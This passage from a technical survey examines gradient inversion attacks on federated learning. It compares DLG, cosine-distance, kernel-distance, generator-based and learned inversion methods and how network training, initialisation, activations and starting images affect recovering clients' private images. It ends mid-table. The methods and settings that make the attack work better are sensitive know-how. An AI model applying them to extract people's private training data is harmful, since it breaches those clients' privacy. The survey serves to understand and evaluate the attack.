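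However, *SAPAG* reports the same kind of failure with a learning rate of 1. Its untrained ResNet-18 had sigmoids and no strides, the same two changes Zhu and colleagues made to ResNet-56. On CIFAR-100, DLG with L-BFGS ended with an MSE of 511 for one choice of random weights and 1.16 for another. An MSE of 511 means a typical pixel was off by more than 20 times the full brightness range. So DLG succeeded on ResNet-56 but failed on a shallower network with the same modifications, and neither paper explains the difference.

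Training also weakens newer attacks, though less severely. *SAPAG* ran its own attack on a LeNet after 1, 5, 10 and 100 passes over the training data. The recovered images were nearly clean after one pass and noisier after ten, but still recognisable after 100. Images the network had trained on were no easier to recover than new images. The paper says that DLG fails on trained networks but gives no figures.

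Guo and colleagues (2025) ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on 64 images from each dataset and also recovered worse copies from a trained ResNet-18 than from an untrained one. In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that most existing attacks succeed only early in training, even when the client sends the gradient of a single image.

Images reconstructed from a trained network have characteristic errors. Geiping and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs. The reconstructions took on typical features of the class, so a capercaillie had bluer feathers than in the original. Objects also moved, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. They attribute this to training on shifted copies of images, which teaches a network to ignore position. In a separate test, they padded images with pixels from the opposite edge instead of the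 zeros that convolutional layers usually add. The attack could then no longer locate the object, which suggests that the border of zeros normally reveals its position.

### Why training hides the image

A trained network makes only a small error on most images, and a small error produces a small gradient. The one-layer example with a bias shows why this hurts the search. Its weight gradient is $r\,x$ and its bias gradient is $r$, where $r$ is the error. Suppose the attacker knows the label and the dummy image differs from the private one by $\Delta x$, in a direction that doesn't affect the output. With weights of $(1,2)$, raising the first input by 2 and lowering the second by 1 is such a direction. The error is then the same for both images, and only the weight gradient differs:

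$$D=r^2\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$$

With the error of 0.9 from the earlier example, a wrong image that differs from the private image by a length of 1 has a gradient distance of 0.81, which gives the search a clear slope to follow. If the target were 0.89 instead of 0, the error would be 0.01 and the same wrong image would have a gradient distance of only 0.0001. The private image would still be the only exact match, but the search would have almost no slope to follow toward it.

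An experiment by Geiping and colleagues supports this explanation. They swapped two rows of weights in the last layer of a trained classifier, so the network confidently chose the wrong class. The errors and gradients grew, and the reconstructions improved enough to cancel the effect of training. An honest-but-curious server can't alter the weights like this, but by the same logic, an image that the trained network misclassifies without tampering should also be easier to recover.

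*Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to any twice-differentiable network. It arranges the second derivatives from DLG's updates in a matrix $J$, with one row per pixel and one column per weight.

If an image changes by a small amount $\Delta x$, its gradient changes by about $J^\top\Delta x$. Now suppose that the attacker matches a gradient that is off by $\delta$. The best match is the $\Delta x$ that brings $J^\top\Delta x$ closest to $\delta$. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution gives the error in the image:

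$$\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert\approx\lVert(JJ^\top)^{-1}J\,\delta\rVert$$

Zhang and colleagues call the right-hand side the inversion influence function. Its size depends on the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $JJ^\top$. Each eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that an attacker could add to the image, and measures how strongly the gradient responds to that pattern. If $\delta$ is random noise with a variance of 1 in every entry, the expected squared error is:

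$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2\approx\sum_i\frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

A single tiny eigenvalue can dominate this sum. In the one-layer example with a known label, the eigenvalues are about 8.9 and 0.75, and a gradient distance of 0.0001 corresponds to an image error between 0.003 and 0.012. When the error $r$ is 0.01, the smaller eigenvalue falls to about 0.00009, and the same gradient distance can correspond to an image error as large as 1.

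Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a one-layer network that fits its example perfectly. Its $J$ has rank one, so the gradient responds to only one pattern in the image, and the attacker cannot detect any other change.

Zhang and colleagues avoid computing $J$ in full by multiplying it by one vector at a time, using the same double backpropagation as DLG. They also derive a lower bound that takes less computation, $\lVert J\delta\rVert/\lambda_{\max}$, which needs only the largest eigenvalue.

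On LeNet, the largest eigenvalue was at least 1 and a few were around 0.01. Shifting the gradient by the same amount along eigenvectors with different eigenvalues $\lambda$ before the attack produced an image error on MNIST that was close to proportional to $1/\lambda$. On CIFAR-10 the error departed from this relationship, but $1/\lambda$ still worked as a lower limit. With a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the bound that takes less computation correlated with a measure of how different the recovered images look from the originals to people.

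The theory assumes that the attacker always finds the single best match, so it predicts how good a copy a successful search can give. DLG may still fail to find the image when the predicted quality is high. When some eigenvalues are close to zero, Zhang and colleagues add a constant to $JJ^\top$ and tune it until the predictions fit the measured errors, so part of the agreement comes from the tuning. The eigenvalues do affect the search, because $D$ curves by $2\lambda_i$ along each pattern near the private image. Eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 therefore create the same kind of long, narrow valley that slowed plain gradient descent in the one-layer example.

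Some images can be much easier to recover from a trained network's gradients than the average for many images. Zhang and colleagues found this for individual images and even whole classes of digit when they attacked slightly noisy gradients from a well-trained MNIST classifier.

Guo and colleagues offer a related explanation, that training a network makes the gradients of different images more similar. As evidence, they use t-SNE to map gradients from CIFAR-100 images in two dimensions, and the points for the trained network lie closer together. The map is only suggestive, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances. But the same effect appears in the one-layer example, where the gradients of different images shrink towards zero as the error shrinks.

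### How large the random weights are

Even on untrained networks, DLG's success depends on how the engineer draws the random weights. *SAPAG* compared two schemes on a sigmoid LeNet, using L-BFGS with up to 500 iterations. One drew every weight uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. The other was Xavier normal initialisation, a standard scheme that draws from a bell curve and uses smaller weights in layers with more connections. These are DLG's average MSEs:

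| Dataset | Uniform weights | Xavier normal weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.000000139 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0000421 | 0.64 |
| LFW | 0.0000427 | 1.27 |

The copies were almost perfect with uniform weights, but with Xavier weights the MNIST result was no better than the noise that DLG starts from. A dummy image of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 has an expected MSE of 1 plus the average squared pixel value of the original. That average is about 0.11 for MNIST digits, so the expected MSE is about 1.11, almost exactly the reported error. The LFW error is also about what you would get by comparing noise with an ordinary photograph, so the search may hardly have moved from its starting point on these two datasets.

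*SAPAG* presents this as a contrast between uniform and normal distributions, but the two schemes also differ in scale. The uniform weights have a standard deviation of 0.29, and the Xavier weights 0.058. In the middle layers of this LeNet, each output sums 300 products of a weight and an input, and a sigmoid passes on at most a quarter of any small change in its input. By a rough calculation, a small random change therefore keeps roughly its size through each such layer with the uniform weights, but shrinks about fourfold with the Xavier weights, to about 1/64 after three layers. This fits *SAPAG*'s observation that the gradients are smaller with normal weights.

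Zhang and colleagues compared four weight initialization schemes on LeNet, attacking slightly noisy gradients of ten images three times each. Uniform weights from −0.5 to 0.5 leaked the most by a wide margin. Normal weights with a variance of 0.5 came second, followed by the two standard schemes, Xavier and Kaiming. Those normal weights had a standard deviation of 0.71, more than ten times that of the Xavier weights in *SAPAG*. They still leaked more than the Xavier weights, so a normal distribution alone doesn't protect an image. Very large weights may leak less than the uniform ones because they push activations towards the flat ends of the activation function, but no experiment here separates the effect of the weights' scale from that of their distribution's shape.

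According to Geiping and colleagues, the small network in the original DLG experiments also had uniformly random weights. DLG looked strongest with these weights, but they are an unusual choice because engineers prefer Xavier and Kaiming initialization, which help networks learn.

*SAPAG* gives a different explanation. With normal weights, most gradient entries are close to zero and a few are large. The gradient distance squares each entry's error, which exaggerates the difference. One entry that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the distance, ten times as much as 1,000 entries that are each off by 0.001. The early steps of the search therefore mostly fix a few large entries, while most of the gradient has little influence.

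This is plausible, but the success of the new attack in *SAPAG* doesn't confirm it. That attack replaces the squared distance with:

$$Q\left(1-e^{-\lVert\nabla W'-\nabla W\rVert^2/\sigma^2}\right)$$

The exponent contains the squared distance for a whole layer, so the formula scales the influence of every entry in that layer by the same factor, and large entries still dominate small ones. The attack also gives more weight to the layers near the image and keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and either change could explain the improvement.

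### Smooth and kinked activation functions

Zhu and Blaschko took the LeNet from the DLG paper and changed only its activation function, from sigmoid to Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. This change increased DLG's error by a factor of about 1.4 million. They also attacked both networks with R-GAP, their layer-by-layer method, and then used the image R-GAP produced as the starting point for DLG.

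| | Sigmoid | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| MSE of DLG from a random start | 0.000000037 | 0.052 |
| MSE of R-GAP | 0.00011 | 0.00000000015 |
| MSE of DLG started from R-GAP's image | 0.0000011 | 0.00048 |
| Condition number, first layer | 18,000 | 1,200 |

R-GAP's result in the right-hand column shows that the Leaky ReLU gradient contained enough information to recover the image, but DLG failed to recover it from a random start. When DLG started from R-GAP's almost perfect copy, it increased the error by a factor of about three million. On the sigmoid network, starting DLG from R-GAP's copy improved that copy and took only 8% of the usual number of iterations.

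Geiping and colleagues' explanation fits this best. The curvature that L-BFGS estimates depends on third derivatives of the loss, which are discontinuous with ReLU. If two successive steps fall on opposite sides of a kink, the change in slope between them is a poor guide to the curvature on either side, and the next step can be far too long. That would explain how the search could move away from an almost exact answer. But it can't explain every failure, because DLG also fails on smooth networks, such as Geiping and colleagues' trained LeNet and the LeNet with Xavier weights in *SAPAG*.

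Zhu and Blaschko point instead to the condition number of each layer's equations, which measures how much a small error can grow when an attacker solves them. It was higher with sigmoid in all three convolutional layers. They argue that an error in a later layer would grow in the layer before it, and that this forces DLG to converge to a better result. This error growth explains why R-GAP, which passes its errors back from layer to layer, did worse with sigmoid. The claim about DLG is less convincing, because poor conditioning normally slows a gradient-based search, as in the one-layer example, and Zhu and Blaschko didn't vary the condition number while keeping the activation function fixed.

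*SAPAG*'s idea that a few large entries dominate the distance applies to both smooth and kinked networks, so it could help explain the failures that Geiping and colleagues' account leaves out. It doesn't explain why DLG would move away from a nearly perfect copy, where every entry already matches closely. The failures probably have more than one cause, and none of these papers tests the explanations against each other on the same network.

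*A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reaches a different conclusion about Leaky ReLU. It describes networks with sigmoid, tanh and Leaky ReLU as vulnerable and says that only plain ReLU prevents full reconstruction, arguing that inactive ReLUs stop passing gradient information back. The paper's attack starts from a different kind of dummy input and adds a term that uses the label, which might help it work despite the kinks in Leaky ReLU.

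Guo and colleagues suggest that sigmoid helps attackers because it is almost a straight line between −2 and 2, where most of its inputs fell in their networks. That approximation is rough, since the slope drops from 0.25 at zero to about 0.10 at either end. Their evidence comes from an attack that adjusts the weights of an image generator to match the gradient. The attack worked with sigmoid and failed with the other activation functions they tried. DLG adjusts pixels directly, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about DLG.

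### Depth, width and normalisation

Studies of the same attack disagree about how much network depth hinders image recovery. Geiping and colleagues tested their attack on ten CIFAR-10 images and found that it got only slightly worse on deeper ResNets. Guo and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100 and found that it got clearly worse from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101. A single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from a ResNet-18. Guo and colleagues think deeper networks give the search more places to get stuck.

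Guo and colleagues' result is the stronger one because it comes from a larger sample. *SAPAG* is consistent with it. On CIFAR-100 with uniform weights, its own attack scored 55.9 dB on LeNet but only 15.2 dB on ResNet-18, though it also used a different optimiser on the deeper network.

Wider networks gave better but less predictable copies. When Geiping and colleagues raised the number of channels in a ResNet-18 from 16 to 128, the best PSNR with several restarts rose from 19 to almost 23 dB. More channels provide more equations about the same image, but an attacker may need more attempts to benefit from them.

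The order of operations inside a network block can affect the attack as much as the block's size. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by the average and spread of its values. In training mode, it calculates these statistics from the client's own batch, which the attacker can't see. In inference mode, it uses stored values, so the layer applies a fixed scaling and shift. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* tested two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth, width and capacity. In training mode, its attack recovered recognisable images from the version with normalisation and ReLU before each convolution, but not from the original design, which has them after it. The original design also became vulnerable when the clients switched to inference mode.

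Dropout randomly switches off units on every pass, so the same image produces a different gradient each time. Wei and colleagues found that their search could not converge on a network with dropout, because the attacker doesn't know which units the client switched off. Pooling layers, which have no weights, didn't stop the attack.

### Where the dummy image starts

Two runs of DLG on the same gradient can end differently because they start from different noise. Wei and colleagues tested this on 100 images per dataset with ten random seeds, using a LeNet for LFW and a ResNet-20 for the two CIFAR datasets. They first read the label from the gradient, then searched with L-BFGS at a learning rate of 1.

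They started the search from ordinary random noise, a small random tile repeated across the image, or an image of a single colour. As a best case, they started from another image of the same class. Each cell gives the average number of iterations in successful runs, then the success rate.

| Starting image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91, 87.1% | 125, 100% | 71, 86.0% |
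| Random tile, 2 by 2 | 28, 97.3% | 62, 98.1% | 25, 100% |
| Random tile, 4 by 4 | 25, 97.6% | 57, 99.5% | 19, 99.7% |
| Plain dark | 34, 99% | 58, 100% | 34, 100% |
| Plain light | 52, 100% | 65, 100% | 51, 100% |
| Plain red | 36, 99% | 59, 100% | 20, 100% |
| Plain green | 78, 96% | 61, 88% | 28, 100% |
| Plain blue | 79, 96% | 62, 100% | 42, 100% |
| Image of the same class | 23, 100% | 35, 100% | 13, 100% |

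Every alternative to random noise needed fewer iterations, often less than half as many. But on CIFAR-100, random noise succeeded every time, while plain green succeeded only 88% of the time, even though Wei and colleagues write that the alternatives always did better. Elsewhere they report success rates for random starts of 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

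The stopping rules affect these numbers. Wei and colleagues stop a run after 300 iterations and count it as a success if the gradient distance falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. With a limit of 100 iterations, random starts succeeded on only 35.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75.4% at 300, so many of the runs that failed at 100 just needed more time. Successful random starts on CIFAR-10 took from 67 to 272 iterations, so the limit of 300 probably also cut off some runs that would have succeeded.

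The threshold is a weak test of success, especially on a well-trained network. In the one-layer example, the wrong image differed from the true one by a vector of length 1, but with an error of 0.01 the squared gradient distance was exactly 0.0001. Wei and colleagues also average image quality over successful runs only, so their SSIM of 0.998 on LFW leaves out the failures. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning*, kept the tiled start, the limit of 300 iterations and a distance threshold.

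Plain and tiled images probably help because they are closer than random noise to real photographs. DLG has no penalty for speckle, so the search tends to leave in any noise from the first dummy that barely affects the gradient. A plain image starts without such noise. Zhu and Blaschko argue that starting from an image of the same class is also less likely to lead to twin data, because random noise tends to begin closer to the twin.

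No starting image is best for every target. *SAPAG* compared random noise with a constant image and found that each was faster and more accurate for some private images. An attacker can try several starting images and keep the result with the lowest gradient distance. A starting image from the same class as the target is harder to get. After reading the label, the attacker could use a public photograph if the class is "dog", but not if the class is one particular patient.

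Wei and colleagues also offer a theorem about the starting point. If $f$ is the function that the attack minimises, $x_0$ the first dummy, $x^*$ the best answer and $T$ the number of iterations, then:

$$f(x_T)-f(x^*)\le\frac{2L\,\lVert x_0-x^*\rVert^2}{T}$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the slope of $f$ can change. A closer starting point gives a smaller bound, which fits the experiments. But the theorem requires $f$ to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Wei and colleagues say that $f$ is generally convex, but it isn't even convex in the one-layer example without a bias, where $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.2)$ both had a gradient distance of zero. If $f$ were convex, it would also be zero halfway between them, at $(0,0)$. The dummy gradient there is zero, so the distance is $0.45^2+0.18^2\approx0.235$.

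Guo and colleagues prove a similar bound under a stronger convexity assumption. In their bound, the effect of the starting distance shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so the start would hardly matter after enough iterations. Neither theorem can explain why some starts never reach the private image, because both assume there are no wrong answers where a search can get stuck.

### Conditions and the evidence for them

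| Condition | Effect on recovery | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training the network | Much worse for DLG, usually worse for newer attacks | Strong: Geiping and colleagues tested 100 images per setting, and Guo and colleagues found the same direction with a newer attack |
| Uniform weights from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of Xavier | Much better on LeNet | Moderate: *SAPAG* and Zhang and colleagues agree, but scale and shape changed together |
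| Sigmoid instead of Leaky ReLU | Much better for DLG | Moderate: a huge effect on one network in Zhu and Blaschko's test, but Wei and colleagues found Leaky ReLU vulnerable |
| More layers | Probably worse | Moderate: Guo and colleagues found a clear decline, Geiping and colleagues a slight one |
| More channels | Better with restarts, but more variable | Weak: ten images and a newer attack |
| Batch normalisation in training mode | Worse for the original ResNet-18 design | Limited: one study with its own attack |
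| Plain or tiled starting image | Faster, usually more reliable | Moderate: three datasets, but one group and a test of success based on gradient distance |
| Starting image from the same class | Fastest of all the starts tested | Moderate for speed, but the attacker needs a suitable image |
| Very small eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$ | Larger image errors for the same gradient mismatch | Good near the private image, but the theory doesn't predict whether a search gets there |

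## Changing the distance, the optimiser and the assumptions about images

Many of DLG's failures come from the search rather than a lack of information, so researchers kept gradient matching but replaced the squared distance and L-BFGS, and added a preference for images that look real. These changes made ordinary trained networks easier to attack, but they also made the attack more likely to produce a convincing image that isn't the private one.

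### Matching the direction of the gradient

Geiping and colleagues compare the gradients by angle. Their attack assumes that the attacker already knows the label, and it solves:

$$\min_{x'\in[0,1]^n}\ 1-\frac{\langle\nabla W',\nabla W\rangle}{\lVert\nabla W'\rVert\,\lVert\nabla W\rVert}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. TV is total variation, the penalty that Wang and colleagues used before DLG, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Unlike DLG, the attack keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

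Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length only reflects how well the network already fits the image. The direction is more informative, because the angle between two images' gradients measures how much a training step on one would change the prediction for the other.

The one-layer example with a bias shows the benefit of cosine distance. Cutting the error from 0.9 to 0.01 shrank the squared gradient distance of a wrong image from 0.81 to 0.0001. Its cosine distance stayed at about 0.163, because a smaller error shortens both gradients without changing their direction.

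But the length of a gradient carries some information about the image. In the example with no bias and a known target, the squared distance was zero only for the private input and its negative, whereas the cosine distance is zero for every nonzero multiple of the private input. The attacker therefore can't tell how bright the image was from the cosine distance.

Geiping and colleagues also note that their distance is equivalent to the Euclidean one if both gradients are first scaled to length 1:

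$$\left\lVert\frac{\nabla W'}{\lVert\nabla W'\rVert}-\frac{\nabla W}{\lVert\nabla W\rVert}\right\rVert^2=2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

A few large entries can therefore dominate the cosine distance just as they dominate DLG's.

### A distance that discounts large mismatches

The Gaussian-kernel distance in *SAPAG*, $Q\,(1-e^{-\lVert\nabla W'-\nabla W\rVert^2/\sigma^2})$, targets those large entries. $Q$ sets how much each layer counts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shared gradient's entries. If training makes the gradient ten times smaller, $\sigma$ also becomes ten times smaller, so the distance adapts to the gradient's scale. Unlike the cosine distance, it requires the dummy gradient to have the right length.

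For a single entry that is off by $u$, the slope of this distance is:

$$\frac{2Q\,u}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-u^2/\sigma^2}$$

The slope rises until $u$ is about $0.71\sigma$ and then falls towards zero. *SAPAG* puts the peak at $\sigma$ because of an algebra error. An entry that is off by $3\sigma$ has about 1/270 of the effect on the search that an entry off by $0.1\sigma$ has. With the squared distance, it would have 30 times the effect.

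This works only if the attacker applies the kernel to each entry separately, rather than to a whole layer as in the printed formula. A middle layer of the LeNet in these tests has 3,600 weights. If the dummy gradient starts out much smaller than the shared one, as the paper reports, the exponent is around −3,600. A computer rounds the exponential to zero, which leaves the search with no slope to follow. The experiments presumably used an entry-by-entry or averaged version.

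Whatever its exact version, the new attack reached 32.4 dB on CIFAR-100 and 45.6 dB on MNIST with a LeNet that had Xavier weights. In the same setting, DLG hardly improved on random noise. Both attacks used L-BFGS, so the difference didn't come from the optimiser.

### Replacing L-BFGS

Unlike L-BFGS, Adam doesn't estimate curvature, so the kinks in a ReLU network do less harm. It keeps running averages of each pixel's slope and squared slope, and sets the step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. Geiping and colleagues give Adam only the sign of each slope and shrink the step size over time. They borrowed the idea from research on adversarial examples, where an attacker also adjusts pixels within a fixed range to change what happens inside a network.

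The experiments changed one part of the attack at a time to measure what each part contributes. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the scores are averages over ten images.

| Version of the attack | PSNR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.12 dB | 1.02 |
| Euclidean distance instead of cosine | 15.13 dB | 0.70 |
| No total variation | 19.96 dB | 0.75 |
| L-BFGS instead of Adam | 5.13 dB | 0.50 |

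The optimiser matters most. L-BFGS reaches only 5.13 dB, which is worse than a plain grey rectangle. However, if Geiping and colleagues used the same tiny L-BFGS learning rate in this test as in their main comparison, part of the gap comes from that setting. The cosine distance adds about 5 dB. Total variation adds 0.16 dB, well within the noise for ten images. They call the benefit of using the signs of the gradient minor and give no figure for it.

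*SAPAG* tests the effects of the optimiser and the distance separately on an untrained ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations. L-BFGS ran for up to 500 iterations, and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for up to 20,000. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

| Images and weights | L-BFGS, squared distance | AdamW, squared distance | AdamW, kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, uniform | −27.1 | 8.5 | 15.2 |
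| CIFAR-100, Xavier | −0.7 | 9.4 | 19.0 |
| LFW, uniform | −25.4 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| LFW, Xavier | −1.1 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, uniform | −31.8 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| ImageNet, Xavier | −36.6 | 5.5 | 12.9 |

AdamW stopped the search from diverging, but with the squared distance its score was still close to that of a grey rectangle. The SSIM in those runs was between 0.56 and 0.76, so the reconstructions probably reproduced shapes much more accurately than brightness. The rest of the improvement came from the kernel distance and the changes made with it. This network was smooth, so non-smoothness can't be the only reason to avoid L-BFGS.

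### Preferring smooth images

When many images match a gradient about equally well, an attacker needs another way to choose among them. But a more natural-looking image can be less accurate. Geiping and colleagues noticed that their reconstructions from a trained ResNet looked better than those from an untrained one, even though their PSNR was lower (13.95 dB versus 19.83 dB).

Total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, is the simplest such preference. A speckled row of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8. A sharp edge (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) and a gradual ramp (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) each have a total variation of only 0.6, so the penalty removes speckle and keeps the edge.

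Some attacks square the differences. The penalty then becomes 0.36 for the edge and 0.12 for the ramp, so the attack favours a blurred edge over a sharp one. Both versions penalise real texture, such as fur or fabric, as much as noise. If the texture hardly affects the gradient, the search smooths it away, and the attacker gets a clean, believable picture with no sign of what is missing.

### Matching statistics from the network

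In GradInversion, Yin and colleagues use the channel averages and variances stored in batch normalisation layers as a description of what real images look like inside the network. Their attack penalises any reconstruction whose own statistics differ:

$$R_{\mathrm{BN}}(x')=\sum_l\lVert\mu_l(x')-\mu_l^{\mathrm{stored}}\rVert_2+\sum_l\lVert\sigma_l^2(x')-\sigma_l^{2\,\mathrm{stored}}\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the channel averages and variances at layer $l$. The attack adds penalties on total variation and large pixel values, and still uses the Euclidean distance between gradients.

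Stored statistics describe the whole training set, so this penalty pulls an unusual image towards the typical one. A very dark photograph, for example, might be reconstructed too bright. On an untrained network, the stored values are usually just the software's defaults and don't describe any images. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, point out that in some federated systems the clients also report the statistics of their own batch. These statistics narrow the search using extra measurements of the private images rather than assumptions about them.

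Yin and colleagues found that searches from different random seeds still ended on different images. Each image had believable features, but objects were in different places and different details were sharp. They therefore run several searches together, align the results, average them, and penalise each search for straying from the average. This reduces errors that vary between seeds, but it can't remove errors that all the searches share, such as the loss of texture caused by the smoothness penalty.

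### Searching inside an image generator

The strongest assumption is that a trained generator could have produced the private image. A generator $G_w$ with weights $w$ turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image. Jeon and colleagues adjust the code so that the generated image's gradient matches the shared gradient. One common generator for CIFAR-sized images has 100 numbers in its code, while each image has 3,072 pixel values.

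The search over codes quickly finds a plausible image and then stalls, because no code produces the private image exactly. GIAS therefore adds a second stage, which fixes the code and adjusts the generator's weights to match the gradient more closely. The order matters because a generator whose weights can change freely can produce almost any image, so it no longer narrows the search.

The test used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, in batches of four, and an untrained ResNet-18. LPIPS compares images by the features that a trained network extracts from them, and is meant to follow human judgement. A lower score means the reconstruction is closer to the original.

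| What the attacker adjusts | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, as in Geiping and colleagues' attack | 13.78 dB | 0.438 |
| Latent code | 14.27 dB | 0.323 |
| Generator weights | 14.70 dB | 0.512 |
| Latent code, then weights (GIAS) | 15.58 dB | 0.302 |
| Pixels, with batch-normalisation statistics | 15.52 dB | 0.365 |
| GIAS, with batch-normalisation statistics | 16.31 dB | 0.286 |

Searching over the code alone improved LPIPS by about a quarter but PSNR by only half a decibel, so the images looked more natural but were not much more accurate. Even at the best PSNR, a typical pixel was off by about 39 levels out of 255.

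Guo and colleagues showed that a latent search can mislead. When they replaced the shared gradient with random noise and gave the attack only the correct label, it still produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object, although nothing in them except the label came from the client. When they attacked CIFAR-100 images with a generator trained on ImageNet, the results showed the wrong kind of object.

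*GIFD* (2023) searches over the values in the generator's intermediate layers as well as the latent code. This can recover more detail than searching the code alone and, unlike GIAS, does not require adapting a separate generator to every image. An attacker with no suitable generator can try to train one. Jeon and colleagues did so using only gradients collected over many rounds or from many clients.

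### What each objective assumes

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, put these choices into one formula. By Bayes' rule, the probability that image $x$ produced the observed gradient $g$ is proportional to $p(g\mid x)\,p(x)$. The factor $p(x)$ describes which images are likely before the attacker sees any gradient, and $p(g\mid x)$ describes which gradients a given image might lead to. An attacker who wants to land within a small distance of the private image should pick the point whose neighbourhood has the highest total probability. As that distance shrinks, the best choice becomes:

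$$\arg\max_x\ \big[\log p(g\mid x)+\log p(x)\big]$$

Suppose the client adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every entry of the gradient. Then:

$$\log p(g\mid x)=C-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert g-\nabla W'(x)\rVert^2$$

If all images are equally likely, $\log p(x)$ is constant and only the squared distance is left, which is DLG's objective when the label is known. So DLG assumes both that the noise is Gaussian and that static is as likely as a photograph.

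| Attack | Assumption about images | Assumption about gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DLG | All equally likely | Gaussian noise |
| Geiping and colleagues | Smooth images are likelier | Only the direction counts |
| Yin and colleagues | Smooth images with moderate pixel values and typical layer statistics are likelier | Gaussian noise |

By the same reasoning, a pure latent search gives zero probability to every image that the generator can't produce. The cosine entry ignores gradient length, so its distribution can't add up to 1 unless the gradients have a maximum length, for example because clients clip them. Its printed formula also has the wrong sign and would reward gradients that point in opposite directions.

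The framework also shows why a smoothness penalty can stop an attack from being exact. If $-\log p(x)$ is $\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$ plus a constant, multiplying everything by $2\sigma^2$ turns the problem into:

$$\min_x\ \lVert g-\nabla W'(x)\rVert^2+2\sigma^2\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

For an unaltered gradient, $\sigma$ is zero, so the penalty should only break ties between perfect matches. With any fixed positive weight, the attack can produce a smoother image whose gradient matches less closely. Accepting a worse match is sensible only when the search can't reach a perfect one anyway.

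Balunović and colleagues tested the theory by adding noise of a known type to gradients from a small ReLU network. They ran every attack with Adam and total variation, and tuned each of the three distances over 480 combinations of settings. On CIFAR-10 with an untrained network and Gaussian noise, the Euclidean distance reached 21.8 dB, while the cosine distance and the sum of absolute differences both reached 21.5 dB. With Laplacian noise, which has more outliers, the sum of absolute differences did best, as the theory predicts, reaching 21.9 dB against 21.0 for Euclidean and 20.9 for cosine.

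These gaps are much smaller than the 5 dB gap in Geiping and colleagues' test. After 500 training steps, the Euclidean distance still did slightly better than the cosine distance under Gaussian noise. The cosine distance may help mainly on well-trained networks, where gradients are tiny, or the Euclidean version in the earlier test may have needed better tuning. Neither experiment shows that one distance is best in every setting.

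### Learning to invert gradients

Some attackers train a network to turn gradients directly into images. In *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, Chen and Liu (2025) build a network whose layers follow those of the attacked network in reverse order, and train it on 10,000 pairs of images and gradients. They assume the attacker gets these pairs by feeding data through a compromised client, but an attacker with the current weights could make them from public images.

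For CIFAR-10 and a LeNet, training the learned network took a little over two hours. It then recovered an image in 0.0025 seconds at 20.4 dB, compared with about 11.3 dB for DLG and for Geiping and colleagues' attack. Its outputs were more useful as starting points for Geiping and colleagues' attack, which then reached 31.3 dB. The same combination raised the score from 10.8 to 31.3 dB on a ResNet with CIFAR-10, and from 7.6 to 17.2 dB on a vision transformer with ImageNet.

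Weak baselines probably inflate those gains, since both older attacks had scored far higher on a LeNet in Geiping and colleagues' tests. The new network's design also explains only part of the gains. A starting point from a simpler learned attack led to 30.9 dB on the LeNet but only 20.5 dB on the ResNet, so the new design mattered much more on the ResNet.

A learned attack can also return a typical image instead of the private one. Chen and Liu train theirs to minimise the squared pixel error, which favours an average of all the images that fit. Their attack did best on images with large areas of one colour and worse on complex scenes. When some of the private images came from classes missing from the training pairs, the direct result on CIFAR-10 fell from 20.4 to 17.4 dB.

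### Low-rank vision transformers

Engineers increasingly adapt a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so clients send far fewer gradient entries. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and marks where each patch belongs with a list of numbers called a positional embedding, which LoRA normally freezes too.

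Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, attacked a small vision transformer of this kind. Full training exposes about 21 million gradient entries, while LoRA at rank 128 exposes about 3.5 million. They found that images with jumbled patches could produce almost the same gradients as the private image. GIAS, which uses a generator, also produced such images, so the generator didn't ensure that the patches were in the right places.

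To fix this, they have the server specify an architecture with trainable positional embeddings at every layer. The gradients of these embeddings help place the patches. The table shows the effect on GIAS for single images.

| Images | Standard LoRA model | With trainable positional embeddings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
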